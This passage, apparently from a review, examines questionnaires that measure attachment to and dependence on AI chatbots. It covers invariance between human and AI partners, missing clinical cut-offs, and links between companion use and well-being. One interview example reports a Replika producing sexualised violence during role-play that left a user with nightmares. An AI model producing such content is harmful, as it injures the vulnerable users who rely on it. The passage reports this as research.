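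Yang, Wang and colleagues also took more care than most to check that their scale measures something distinct. Its scores correlated only weakly with addiction to short videos (0.219), and a model with two separate factors fitted far better than one that merged them (CFI of 0.919 against 0.473). This rules out the possibility that the scale just identifies teenagers who overuse their phones. The test was fairly easy to pass, though, because craving a chatbot's company is obviously different from watching endless clips. As the researchers acknowledge, they haven't shown that the scale measures something different from frequent or problematic AI use, which would be harder.

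### New items

The eight-item AI Chatbot Dependence Scale draws on earlier questionnaires and on interviews. Barrios, Torales and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, tested a Spanish version on 200 students in Paraguay. A single-factor model fitted fairly well (CFI of 0.994, RMSEA of 0.081), and the scale had an alpha of 0.833. The item about life without AI chatbots being uncomfortable had the highest loading, at 0.87.

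Barrios and colleagues define dependence as relying on chatbots for academic support, social interaction or emotional reassurance, but none of the eight items on their scale covers comfort, loneliness or affection. Only ten of the 200 students used chatbots mainly for emotional support. Scores on the scale had almost no correlation with anxiety (0.07) or depression (0.10), as one would expect if they mostly reflected how much students relied on AI for coursework.

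Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026), in *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, aimed to measure emotional dependence on chatbots separately from task use and time spent. They tested five items on 5,855 people, many more than in any other study described here. The items formed a single factor and worked the same way for both sexes and across school stages, so researchers can compare those groups' scores. Weak correlations with task use and time spent would be the best evidence that the items measure emotional dependence in particular.

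The 12-item Large Language Model Dependency Scale (LLM-D12) has separate scores for instrumental (functional) dependency and relationship dependency. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026) gives the English wording of several items, including "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy" for instrumental dependency and "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion" for relationship dependency. Among 386 Spanish users, Tran and colleagues found support for the two-factor structure, with alphas of 0.86 for the instrumental items and 0.85 for the relationship items. People who scored higher on either kind of dependency also tended to score higher on internet addiction and to find their chatbot more trustworthy.

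Splitting the score is an improvement, but "relationship dependency" is a misleading name. Nearly everyone who uses a companion app could agree that they treat it as a companion and tell it about their private life, so they would get a high score even if they could easily stop using it. The item closest to a sign of harm is "It helps me feel less alone, reducing the need to talk to others", but even that could describe someone who uses the app late at night when nobody else is available. The researchers who use the scale say that dependency in their sense isn't necessarily a problem, so the score is better read as a measure of companionship than of emotional dependence.

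### Separation and withdrawal

Attachment and addiction overlap most in what people say about being without AI. One question comes from WHOTO and the other, translated from the Spanish, from the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale:

| Source | Item |
|---|---|
| Attachment questionnaire | Is AI among those you don't like to be away from? |
| Dependence questionnaire | If I couldn't use AI chatbots, I would feel anxious or uncomfortable. |

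A person who agrees with an attachment item about distress at separation will probably agree with a similar item on a dependence scale. Attachment theory treats this distress as part of a healthy bond, as when a mother feels uneasy on her first night away from her baby, while addiction research counts it as withdrawal. So if a study finds that attachment to AI predicts dependence on it, part of the correlation may come from asking participants nearly the same question twice.

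One way to distinguish attachment from dependence is to ask whether the user would accept a substitute. A smoker who has run out of cigarettes will usually accept another brand. If ChatGPT is down and a student feels fine after switching to Gemini, the student missed the service it provided. If a user has five other chatbots on her phone and still misses the one she has talked to since her mother died, that is much more like attachment.

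This question would help identify attachment, but it can't rule out dependence, since a person can be attached to one companion and also unable to control their use of it. To identify dependence, researchers have to ask whether the user has tried and failed to cut down, and what they have lost because of the relationship.

### Equal totals, different lives

Tran and colleagues point out that someone who uses AI heavily to save time and someone who uses it to cope with loneliness can get similar scores for problematic use. On the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale, for example, users rate eight items from 1 to 7. A student who hands most of his homework to a chatbot might score about the same as a woman who can't fall asleep until her companion has sent her a goodnight message.

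| Item, in short | Ben | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Would feel anxious or uncomfortable without chatbots | 2 | 7 |
| Needs to open one before starting work | 7 | 1 |
| Would find it hard to get information without them | 6 | 1 |
| Seeks their help even with easy tasks | 7 | 1 |
| Prefers them to other people or activities | 1 | 6 |
| Keeps them open in the background | 5 | 6 |
| Spends more and more time on them | 3 | 5 |
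| Would find life without them uncomfortable | 3 | 7 |
| Total (8 to 56) | 34 | 34 |

Ben's and Marta's totals are both well above the average of 21.8 in Paraguay. Ben may fail an exam that he has to sit without a chatbot, but he could lose access for the whole summer and hardly notice. Marta would manage the exam, but she might not sleep for a week if she lost access. It would be useless to tell Ben to see a therapist or Marta to practise writing essays.

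The scale also has no item about sleep, which is Marta's main problem. She can't sleep without her goodnight message, which is worrying even though the message itself might be harmless, as it is for many couples. A question about how much she enjoys the message wouldn't measure this.

It would take four scores to describe people like Ben and Marta properly:

- **Warm attachment** is how much someone turns to a particular companion for comfort and security.
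- **Heavy use** is the amount of time they spend, preferably taken from the app's records.
- **Functional dependence** is how far they rely on AI for tasks and decisions.
- **Emotional dependence** is how far they have lost control over using it to manage their feelings, or come to harm from doing so.

Use, attachment and dependence can each be high while the others are low. For example, a translator may use a chatbot for nine hours a day, feel nothing for it and be able to work without it.

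Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters in practice. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, of whom 168 used AI for companionship. With other circumstances held equal, people with average social networks who used AI for companionship scored 1.18 points lower on a three-item loneliness scale than those who did not. Among the users, however, each extra point of emotional dependence was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness, after adjusting for how often they used it. A single score for "AI companionship" would have mixed these opposite associations.

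The survey can't show what caused what. Lonely people may become more dependent, and people who are less lonely may be more open to trying AI. But the opposite signs are hard to explain if companionship and dependence are the same thing. Li and colleagues found that love for AI correlated much more strongly with emotional dependence than with functional dependence, which also supports keeping the scores separate.

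*Development and Validation of a Measurement Toolkit for Emotional and Relational Engagement with AI in Emerging Adults* comes close to this approach. Its three scales, given to 1,406 students in Shanghai, measure what students use AI for (from practical tasks to personal disclosure), how emotionally attached they are to it, and whether they think it offers something unique. The toolkit would still need a measure of impaired control or harm.

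### How often studies mix them up

In the studies they reviewed, Dagnino and colleagues compared what the researchers said they were studying with the content of the questionnaire items. The table counts the studies with a stated concept. Two of them appear in two rows.

| What the researchers said they studied | Studies | Studies with matching items |
|---|---|---|
| Addiction or compulsive use | 15 | 7 |
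| Cognitive overreliance | 7 | 2 |
| Emotional dependence | 6 | 1 |

Of the six studies of emotional dependence, only the survey about love for ChatGPT by Chen, Jing and colleagues was classified as a match. Four of the others used items about addictive behaviour, and the fifth used a mixture. These classifications depend on the reviewers' judgement, and the search ended in July 2025, so newer scales such as Wei and colleagues' are missing. Still, several of the classifications would have to change for the result to be good.

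One study in the review, presented as a study of dependence in a learning context, included items that measure different things. "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" concerns loss of control, "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" concerns attachment, and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information" may reflect only a good opinion of the product. When these items are added together, the total is hard to interpret.

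The labels can also mislead. One 18-item scale has a factor called "functional dependence", which Dagnino and colleagues think mostly measures trust in what the model writes. They note that elsewhere in addiction research the same phrase refers to dependence that impairs a person's functioning, not to harmless reliance.

Diel and colleagues reached similar conclusions from 119 articles on mental health harms, 36 of them about dependence. They found that measures based on addiction symptoms may not separate emotional from functional dependence, while measures based on the relationship may pick up strong attachment in users who show no sign of dependence. Nineteen of the 36 articles were surveys that looked for correlations at a single point in time. If their measures mix emotional and functional dependence, a correlation between "AI dependence" and depression could come from depressed people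 seeking comfort, from students who have fallen behind and delegate their work, or from both.

### Is it addiction?

Researchers disagree about whether to call dependence on AI an addiction, even when they agree about the behaviour. One 2025 paper in the review by Dagnino and colleagues states that AI dependency is now recognised as a specific form of behavioural addiction. Another from the same year distinguishes the two, on the grounds that dependence may lead to poor time management but rarely causes the kind of damage that addiction does.

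The best argument for calling dependence on AI companions an addiction is that some users describe the symptoms a clinician would look for. Diel and colleagues summarise an analysis of forum posts about teenagers' overreliance on Character.AI, which found accounts of withdrawal, growing use and relapse, along with lost sleep and falling grades. "Attachment" would understate these problems. Using the established addiction framework also lets researchers compare chatbots with gaming and social media, and draw on what is already known about helping people cut down.

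The main objection to these scales is that researchers build in what they ought to test. If they copy items about tolerance and withdrawal from a gaming questionnaire, the answers may well form a coherent factor, but this can't show that relationships with AI have the same structure as a gaming problem. The copied items will also miss anything specific to companions, such as grief when an update changes their personality. There is also no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction. Even internet gaming disorder, the model for the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, appears in the American diagnostic manual only as a condition that needs more research.

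Some critics add that heavy use of chatbots is a way of coping with other problems. Diel and colleagues describe a study that followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but not the reverse. This doesn't show that chatbots aren't addictive, because unhappiness also leads people to drink, and alcohol is addictive.

A more serious worry is that the label will be applied to people who are doing well. A housebound person who talks to a companion for hours may show salience, mood modification and distress when it is unavailable, yet be better off than before. Having few alternatives makes this person dependent in Emerson's sense, but it does not make them ill.

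"Addiction" may be the right word for a minority of users who repeatedly try and fail to stop and who suffer serious harm. Existing questionnaires can't show how large that minority is. Until they can, it is safer to call a high score emotional dependence if the items ask about lost control or harm, and attachment if they don't.

### Why there is no clinical cut-off

No scale for dependence on AI has a clinically validated cut-off, a score above which a person probably has a problem that needs treatment. Barrios and colleagues say this of the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale. Wei and colleagues suggest that their five items could support screening, but screening requires a cut-off, and good reliability doesn't establish one. Diel and colleagues found no measure that both focused on the relationship with the chatbot and had been validated for clinically relevant symptoms of addiction.

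Researchers can divide dependence scores into bands, but the bands may mean very little. Diel and colleagues report a survey of 1,000 users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. Either there is a vast public health problem, or the term "dependence" has come to include ordinary use.

The two-item depression questionnaire that Barrios and colleagues gave their students has a validated cut-off. Its developers proposed a threshold of 3 out of 6, which identifies about 83% of people with major depression (sensitivity) and correctly rules it out for about 92% of people without it (specificity). They could calculate these figures because they could compare the scores with an accepted diagnosis.

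Even a scale that accurate would produce many false alarms if the problem were rare. Suppose that 3% of companion users are emotionally dependent in a clinical sense. Out of 1,000 users, 30 would have the problem and the scale would flag about 25 of them. It would also flag 8% of the other 970, or about 78 people:

25 / (25 + 78) = 0.24

Only about a quarter of the people flagged would have the problem. That error rate might be acceptable if a high score only led to a conversation with a counsellor, but it would be much harder to defend if an app used the score to lock people out of a relationship they valued.

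To validate a cut-off score for dependence on AI companions, clinicians would first have to agree on what counts as a case, presumably including impaired control and persistent harm. They would then interview a large group of users without knowing their scores. Volunteers from the general public would include few severe cases, so researchers would also have to recruit people who had sought help. The researchers could then choose the score that best separates cases from non-cases and check it on new people.

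The same cut-off might not work for every age group, country or language. The researchers would also need to follow people over time to see whether those above the cut-off do worse than those below it. Interviews with family members would help, because users who have lost control may not notice, and those who feel ashamed may exaggerate.

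## Whether scales made for human partners work for machines

Researchers adapted many of the questionnaires for AI companions from ones about spouses, friends or colleagues, changing little more than the word "partner". Comparing the scores is fair only if someone who felt the same way about a chatbot and a husband would give the same answers about both. Otherwise, the scores can't show that people feel less close to a chatbot than to a husband, or just as satisfied.

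### One item about sacrifice

Suppose a closeness scale includes the item "My partner would make sacrifices for me", which people rate from 1 to 7. Ruth gives her husband a 6 because he once turned down a job abroad so that she could keep hers. Daniel feels just as close to his AI companion but gives it a 2 because he knows software has nothing to give up. The item therefore understates how close he feels compared with Ruth.

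Factor analysis treats each answer as a sum:

answer = intercept + (loading × closeness) + error

If zero stands for average closeness, the intercept is the typical answer of someone who feels averagely close. The loading is how much the answer rises with each extra unit of closeness. To test invariance, researchers fit this model to answers about people and answers about AI at the same time, and make it stricter in three steps:

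- *Configural invariance* requires the same items to belong to the same factors in both groups. It would fail if sacrifice and comfort formed one factor for husbands but two for chatbots.
- *Metric invariance* also requires equal loadings. It would fail if closer couples gave the sacrifice item higher ratings while AI users chose 1 or 2 however close they felt.
- *Scalar invariance* also requires equal intercepts. It would fail if closeness raised the answers equally in both groups, but answers about AI started three points lower.

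If the fit gets clearly worse at one step, the groups differ in whatever that step forced to be equal. A common rule of thumb is that CFI should not fall by more than 0.01. Metric invariance is enough to test whether closeness relates to loneliness in the same way in both groups, but comparing the groups' averages also requires scalar invariance.

The table shows what happens to an invented four-item scale if both groups feel equally close and only the sacrifice item's intercept differs between them.

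| Item | Human partner | AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| I feel close to my partner | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| I tell my partner things I tell nobody else | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| My partner comforts me when I am upset | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| My partner would make sacrifices for me | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.75 |

The AI group scores 0.75 points lower even though nobody in it feels less close. Other items could have the opposite effect. Rupprechter, Dienlin and Hartmann (2026), in *AI-RP*, point out that a chatbot always replies, while a colleague might not. An item such as "My partner answers whenever I need to talk" would favour the AI. If a scale included both items, the errors could cancel out and hide a real difference in closeness.

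Researchers can leave a bad item out of the comparison or let its intercept differ between the groups, an approach called partial invariance. But the invariance test only detects items that shift relative to the others. If the word "chatbot" made people take a point off every answer, all the items would shift equally, and the result would look like a real difference in closeness.

### Invariance tests in practice

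*Is the process of successful sexual aging different*, a study of older Germans, found that people with and without a partner could not be directly compared on their average scores for a scale's underlying factors. CFI was 0.977 when only the factors had to match across the groups and 0.973 with equal loadings, but it fell to 0.919 with equal intercepts. One of the two items with the largest differences was about a partner's negative reactions for people who had a partner, and about the difficulty of finding one for people who did not. Replacing "partner" with "AI" can change a question's meaning just as much, even when almost all the wording stays the same.

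A scale can also pass the test even though its items work differently across groups. *Psychometric validation of the Turkish Brief General AI Self-Efficacy Scale* compared 700 people who knew little about AI with 176 who knew more. Requiring equal loadings lowered CFI by only 0.009, within the usual limit. Yet the loadings were much lower in the less knowledgeable group, and some were negative. A scale for AI companions could likewise work differently for newcomers and for people who have used a companion for years.

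Researchers often test scales about AI for invariance, but usually between groups of users. *Validity and Reliability Analysis of the Artificial Intelligence–Digital Life Balance Scale* found all three kinds of invariance between men and women. *Construction and validation of the Emotional Trust in Artificial Intelligence Scale (CEIA)* found equal loadings for men and women, but only some of the intercepts were equal. Published tests of invariance between human and AI partners are hard to find, and the two survey comparisons described next don't report any. If men and women can differ in how they answer an item about trusting AI, answers are likely to differ much more depending on whether the item is about a human partner or a chatbot.

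### Are AI relationships as satisfying?

In *The Imitation of Intimacy*, Masterson, Ye and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison so far. They surveyed 150 people in the United States, of whom 50 had a partner they saw in person, 50 had a long-distance partner and 50 had an intimate relationship with an AI such as ChatGPT or Character.AI. The long-distance group helped separate the effect of having a human partner from the effect of physical presence. All three groups answered the same questions, with "partner" changed to "chatbot" for the AI group.

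Masterson and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction between relationships with AI and those with people, and conclude that the two can be about equally satisfying. However, they compared satisfaction only after adjusting for intimacy, age and loneliness. Intimacy was the best predictor of satisfaction (a coefficient of 0.56), and it averaged 5.70 out of 7 with AI, 6.16 with long-distance partners and 6.18 with partners seen in person. If people with equal intimacy are equally satisfied, then AI users should be less satisfied overall, by about 0.3 standard deviations based on the published figures. The researchers don't give the groups' average satisfaction, which would show whether this is true.

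Even a simple comparison of averages would have been imprecise, because with 50 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference is about 0.4 standard deviations. The study could easily miss a moderate difference. The groups also weren't matched as closely as planned. The human relationships were supposed to have lasted between 7 and 18 months, but they averaged 22 and 24 months.

The items may also have worked differently for AI. Masterson and colleagues dropped an item about love from the satisfaction scale because it was only weakly related to the other items. They don't say whether this was true in every group. If people mean something different by loving a chatbot, dropping the item removed a difference between the groups. The finding of lower intimacy with AI is uncertain for a similar reason. The eight intimacy items cover the partner's disclosures as well as the user's,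 and a chatbot has no private life to disclose. If AI users rated one of the eight items three points lower for that reason, their average would fall by 0.375, which is most of the gap.

Selection probably raised satisfaction with AI too. Everyone in the AI group had confirmed that the relationship was intimate, and unhappy users can simply delete the app, while unhappy spouses may stay because of children or a shared mortgage. The study is decent evidence that people who choose and keep an intimate relationship with AI can be satisfied with it, but it can't show that such relationships are generally as satisfying as human ones.

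Answers to open questions suggest that a scale for couples leaves out parts of people's relationships with AI. People in all three groups talked about feeling understood, but only AI users mentioned privacy without being asked, and 27 of the 50 were interested in giving the relationship a physical form.

### The same raters for both

When the same people rate both human and machine partners, someone who rates everything generously will do so for both, so generous raters don't distort the comparison. Niu and colleagues did this in their experiment with video introductions, but they ran a single factor analysis, which could fit well even if some items worked differently for the real student.

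They defend asking whether participants would legally marry an AI character, arguing that a low rating would show where people draw the line between humans and machines, not a fault in the measure. This is a good argument for reporting the item by itself. It is less convincing when the item is averaged into a commitment score, because people can reject such a marriage on legal grounds alone. Average commitment to the AI characters was well above the minimum, so many participants must have ignored the law and imagined that they could marry one. The item could therefore measure legal knowledge in some participants and attraction in others.

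A better way to test for this problem would be an experiment that changes only what people believe about their partner. Kleinert et al. came close in two randomised studies of 492 people, in which people felt closer to AI than to human partners only when the AI was labelled as human. People who think they are talking to AI may feel less close, or they may read the questions differently. Comparing answers item by item would help distinguish these explanations. If the AI label mainly lowered answers about the partner's feelings, the wording would be a likely cause. If it lowered all answers equally, a real loss of closeness would be more plausible, though the invariance test could not prove it.

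### Influence, needs and the freedom to leave

Relationship science gives reasons to expect particular scale items to fail with chatbots. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, compare chatbot conversations with the defining features of close relationships between people. They accept that a person and a chatbot can influence each other, talk often about many subjects and keep this up over time, and that users can feel supported and connected. Their main objection is that chatbots make only superficial requests, so users miss the benefits of negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for them. Keeler and Murphy (2026), in *Chatbots and human-human relationships*, raise a related worry as a question for research, asking whether people may socialise less if they can get the benefits of a relationship without the effort of maintaining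 one.

If this analysis is right, items about receiving comfort should transfer fairly well, items about compromise should transfer badly, and items about mutual influence should fall somewhere in between. A user can change how a companion behaves, but in ways that would be impossible with a person. One woman interviewed by Manoli and colleagues was heartbroken when her Replika said it wanted a holiday from her for a week or two. She begged for forgiveness, then erased the conversation from its memory. She might agree that she and her companion influence each other, but she would mean something very different from a wife who gave the same answer about her husband.

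Users also see needs as less one-sided than the theory suggests. Another woman told Manoli and colleagues that she felt ethical obligations towards her companion and backed up their chats at least once a month to protect him. Users can therefore give a sensible answer to an item about what they do for the companion, even if the companion needs nothing.

Another difference is that a human partner can leave. The same woman valued her Replika's stability because it was "not going to walk away", even if leaving might be the best choice for it. If a scale includes the item "I am confident that my partner will stay with me", a wife who agrees is expressing trust in her husband's devotion, while a companion user can agree simply because the companion has no choice. The item would make AI relationships look more secure than they are, especially since the company can still close the service.

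### Starting with the machine

Some scholars argue that a machine cannot be a companion unless it has a mind and can choose to take part. Banks and Li reply that users' experience arguably depends more on whether they perceive a mind in the machine than on whether it has one. On this view, the interaction is a real social experience for the user whatever the machine feels, and researchers can measure that experience without deciding whether AI is conscious.

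This is a reason to write new items instead of adapting old ones. For example, Banks's items about "my connection with" a named companion don't require users to judge what that companion would give up.

Purpose-built scales make it harder to compare AI with people. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the items they wrote for AI lovers differ too much from those of the human scale for a direct comparison, but they still discuss resemblances between the two kinds of love. For example, they observe that women scored higher than men on playful love and lower on friendship-based love. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.094 and 0.062), so they are weak evidence of a resemblance.

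This drawback is acceptable for most practical purposes. A company that wants to know whether an update has damaged users' bonds only has to compare scores for AI with other scores for AI. Researchers who want to compare AI with human partners could use a short set of items that pass an invariance test, and add separate items for what is specific to each.

Scales for *parasocial* relationships, the one-sided bonds that people form with celebrities or television characters, don't assume that the other party cares, which may be an advantage when studying chatbots. But Rupprechter and colleagues object that chatbots do respond, and that researchers often confuse parasocial interaction, which happens during an encounter, with the lasting relationship. A viewer who says that a newsreader seems to be talking to her personally is describing an illusion, but the same statement about a chatbot is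 accurate because it is responding to her.

### What people expect of each kind of partner

People also judge human and AI partners by different standards. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 American adults to imagine the world ten years from now. Participants read about seven kinds of relationship, including close friends, romantic partners, and teacher and student. Depending on the version, the pair was either two humans or a human and a superintelligent AI. They then rated how far each party should show care, follow a hierarchy, trade favours or behave romantically.

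Overall, participants were more reluctant to apply norms of care and romance to pairs that included an AI. They also wanted humans to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship, even when the AI was the teacher and the human the student. But for romantic partners, expectations about trading favours were similar whether or not the pair included an AI, with a gap between the two distributions of answers of at most 15 percentage points. Unsurprisingly, participants rejected romance between teacher and student in both cases.

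These expectations could affect answers about actual behaviour. Someone who thinks a wife should have an equal say but an AI should defer to its user might rate both as "respectful", even if the wife argues and the AI always gives in. Likewise, someone who expects little from a partner and gets little could be as satisfied as someone who expects and gets a lot.

Reinecke and colleagues asked the general public what ought to happen with an imaginary AI far more capable than a human, not what happens with the AI they use. People who already have an AI partner may have different standards, so the study is a limited guide to companion users. Its results are most useful for choosing which scale items to test first, such as those about equality, romance and what the user owes the companion.

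### One answer, two meanings

The people Manoli and colleagues interviewed often felt deeply attached to a chatbot while refusing to treat it as fully human, a pattern the researchers call *bounded personhood*. One man described his Replika as "like a person but better" but said he wasn't ready to believe she really had thoughts and emotions. A ChatGPT user doubted the chatbot was alive, yet felt that deleting the app would be like killing it. Many said the conversation felt real while it was happening and they had doubts only when they stopped to think.

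Rupprechter and colleagues' explanation is that people respond automatically to humanlike behaviour while knowing that they are dealing with a machine, much as someone can feel afraid on a virtual crane without thinking they might fall. They compare this to an optical illusion that can be seen in two ways. If they are right, a user's answer to "My companion cares about me" may depend on whether they have just finished a warm conversation or just read a consent form about research on AI.

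Two users can also give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose Irene and Paul both choose 6 for that item. Irene means that her companion has feelings for her, while Paul means that it treats him kindly. If both became convinced that chatbots feel nothing, Irene might change her answer to 2 while Paul kept his 6, even if their companions' behavior had not changed.

People like Irene and people like Paul are probably both common among companion users. In the survey by Manoli and colleagues, 27.7% of Replika users believed some AI was already sentient, 55.4% thought it would be in the future and 16.8% thought it never would be. Only 8.9% of ChatGPT users thought AI was already sentient.

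Writing new items doesn't remove this problem. The test statistics Banks reports imply that the two companionship factors together explained about 42% of the variation in users' belief that their companion could think and plan, and about 36% of the variation in their belief that it could feel. Believing that a companion has a mind may strengthen the bond, or a strong bond may encourage that belief. The belief may also change how people understand an item such as the one about "mutual care".

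Banks and Li found signs that such beliefs matter before a relationship begins. Their participants rated the mental abilities of AI in general before meeting Jackie, the Replika character. People who believed more strongly that AI can feel went on to see more potential for togetherness with Jackie, and those who believed more strongly that it can think saw more potential for a rewarding exchange. Some differences in their ratings of Jackie may therefore reflect their existing opinions about machines. The researchers ran this analysis after the main one and had usable answers from only 38 people, so a larger study should repeat it.

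Researchers don't need a human comparison group to find out how much these beliefs distort a scale. They could test invariance between companion users who think their companion has feelings and those who don't. If the believers gave higher answers about mutual care than equally close sceptics, the item would have different intercepts in the two groups. It would also help to ask two questions instead of one:

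- While we are talking, it feels as if my companion cares about me.
- When I think about it, I believe that my companion cares about me.

Paul could agree with the first and reject the second, and his answers would describe bounded personhood better than any single score.

### In character and out

Role-play can give a questionnaire item another meaning. The man who called his Replika better than a person also described himself as married to her, and they were expecting a virtual child. Yet he told Manoli and colleagues that this world was "make-believe", and he missed being able to hold hands in the park. If asked whether he and his partner were planning a future together, he could truthfully answer yes within the role-play or no outside it. Researchers could then underestimate how much the marriage matters to him if he scored low, or conclude that he had confused it with reality if he scored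 high.

Bad experiences raise the same difficulty. The woman who backed up her chats had nightmares for days after her Replika produced sexualised violence during role-play. She didn't blame her companion, because she thought the words came from programming that Replikas don't control. In human couples, people who agree with "My partner has said things that really hurt me" would normally feel less close to their partners. Users who blame the software rather than the character might agree without feeling less close, in which case the item's loading, as well as its intercept, would differ between the two groups.

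Researchers could tell people to answer as themselves and not as their character. That would be clearer, but some users don't separate the two, and the instruction might change their answers. Asking users how much of the relationship is role-play would at least show whose answers need careful interpretation.

### Across languages and cultures

Translating a scale can change how human a companion seems. In Mandarin, the words for "he", "she" and "it" are pronounced the same but written with different characters. Using "it" in a written questionnaire reminds people that their companion is a machine, and using "he" or "she" encourages them to think of a person, but neither would happen if the same item were read aloud.

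Differences between countries are also hard to interpret without an invariance test. Li and colleagues suggest that collectivist culture may help explain why their participants scored low on playful love for AI, as East Asians also do in research on human love. But all their participants lived in mainland China, so the study can't separate the effects of culture from those of the new items or of having an AI lover. Kasturiratna and Hartanto's study is better suited to comparison because it includes two countries, but a reliable scale alone wouldn't justify saying that people in one country are more attached to AI than people in the other.

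A study that compared both countries and types of partner would need people in each country to rate a human and an AI. Suppose American and Chinese users felt equally close to their AI companions and gave their spouses the same ratings for willingness to make sacrifices. On that item, however, the Americans rated their companions two points lower than their spouses, and the Chinese users rated theirs four points lower. If the scale averaged four items, this one item would make the Chinese users seem half a point less close to their companions than the Americans.

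## How scores relate to chat records, time and experiments

Researchers have checked bond scores against evidence from outside the questionnaire by comparing users' answers with their chats, questioning the same people again weeks or months later, and changing a chatbot's behaviour to see whether the scores change.

### Stated purpose and actual chats

The fullest comparison of answers with chat records comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. Of these, 237 also donated chats, which came to 4,664 sessions and about 465,000 messages. (Stanford University (2026) gives 244 donors, a figure from an earlier version of the paper.)

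The researchers identified companionship use in three ways. They asked people to choose their main purpose from a list, had a language model classify people's descriptions of the relationship, and had language models summarise and classify each donated session. The table shows how common companionship use was by each measure and how it related to well-being among people who used chatbots with equal intensity.

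| Measure of companionship use | How common | Coefficient for well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen as main purpose | 11.8% of all users | −0.48 |
| Mentioned in the description | 51.0% of all users | −0.32 |
| Found in the chats | 92.9% of donors, at least once | −0.27 (for the share of sessions) |

The first figure is probably too low, because people could choose only one purpose and many came mainly for entertainment. The second may be too high, because the question asked for a few keywords and offered "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples, according to the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. Two of these four words count as companionship, so someone who just copied "friend" would qualify.

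The third measure has a very low threshold. Donors gave about 20 sessions each, so a person who sought companionship in one session out of eight would have a 93% chance of qualifying. The measure also includes role-play. In one example of "emotional and social support", the user asks a wise being for the strength to carry on their legacy during a conflict, which sounds more like a fantasy story than a request for support. Three annotators agreed well about whether the model's classifications were right (Fleiss' kappa of 0.84), but approving a plausible label is easier than choosing one without seeing the model's answer.

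The paper also reports that 47.8% of donors who named another main purpose had at least one companionship chat. That can't be right if 92.9% of all donors had one. If donors named companionship as their main purpose as often as other users, and all who named it had such a chat, the overall figure would be only 54%.

The chats support the idea that people seek companionship more often than they name it as their purpose, but they don't show how much more often. Researchers who define "companion users" by their main purpose will miss many people, but they will include nearly everybody if a single companionship chat is enough to qualify.

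### Well-being and intensity

All three measures linked companionship to lower well-being, and their agreement is reassuring because they have different errors. Well-being was the average of six items covering life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. The paper calls the coefficients standardised, but the intercept of 4.57 suggests well-being was still in its original units. If so, people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower than people who used it as intensively for other purposes.

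Zhang and colleagues report that this link was stronger among intensive users. However, this was true only when they used people's stated main purpose, and not when they used descriptions or chats. It is also easy to misread. Among people with other main purposes, each extra point of intensity went with 0.30 points more well-being. Among those who came for companionship, the figure was

0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01

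Intensive companionship users therefore reported about the same well-being as light ones. The gap between companionship users and other users grew with intensity because, among the others, intensive users were happier than light ones. But companionship users who were more willing to disclose personal information reported lower well-being (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30), though again only on the first measure.

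The intensity score combines heavy use with something close to attachment, so it is not a measure of hours of use. Only one of its seven items is about time spent chatting. The others include being proud of using chatbots, feeling out of touch without them and being sorry if they disappeared. A single-factor model had a CFI of 0.96 and an RMSEA of 0.10, which is at the threshold for poor fit. Treating behaviour and attitudes as separate factors improved these to 0.98 and 0.08. The researchers kept a single score because the two factors correlated at 0.88 and the main results did not change, which is reasonable for their analysis.

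### Who donates their chats

People who donate their private chats may differ from people who don't. In this study, donors were more often single, had used Character.AI for longer, were more willing to confide in chatbots and had lower well-being. The supplement's text describes donors as more intensive users, but its table shows the opposite. Donors also chose which conversations to share, so those conversations may not be typical of their chats.

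Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman selection model to correct for the fact that only some participants donated their chats. The model first estimates how likely each person is to donate, then uses that estimate to adjust the link between chats and well-being. This works best when the first step includes a variable that affects donation but has no direct effect on well-being, such as a randomly varied payment. Here, the first step used only age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform, all of which are also in the well-being model. The correction therefore depends heavily on assumptions about how unmeasured differences are distributed. It is better than no correction, but results from the 237 volunteers may still be biased.

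### Why a correlation has no direction

If people with stronger bonds to an AI companion are lonelier, the correlation alone can't establish why. The companion may have made them lonely by taking up evenings they would have spent with friends. They may have been lonely first and turned to the companion for company. Or something else, such as moving to a new city or falling ill, may have caused both the bond and the loneliness.

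In the Character.AI survey, people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main purpose, as one would expect if loneliness came before chatbot use. But the survey can't rule out the other explanations, as the paper acknowledges. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) nevertheless makes a causal claim in its headline. An AI-generated entry on an OECD website, *AI Companions Linked to Increased Loneliness and Poorer Well-Being* (2026), states that use of the chatbots "has directly led to psychological harm". Both also single out users with few social contacts, although the study found no sign that the link between companionship and well-being was stronger for them.

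The size of a correlation can also be misleading, because people answer both questionnaires in the same sitting. If a habit of agreeing with statements accounts for 15% of the variation in bond scores and 15% of the variation in loneliness scores, the two will correlate at 0.15 even if nothing else links them. Reversed items, which Banks's scale lacks, reduce this problem.

Overlapping items also inflate correlations, as they do between attachment and dependence scales. People who never feel alone have little reason to agree with the LLM-D12 item about AI helping them feel less alone, so any correlation between that scale and loneliness would exist partly because the scale also picks up loneliness.

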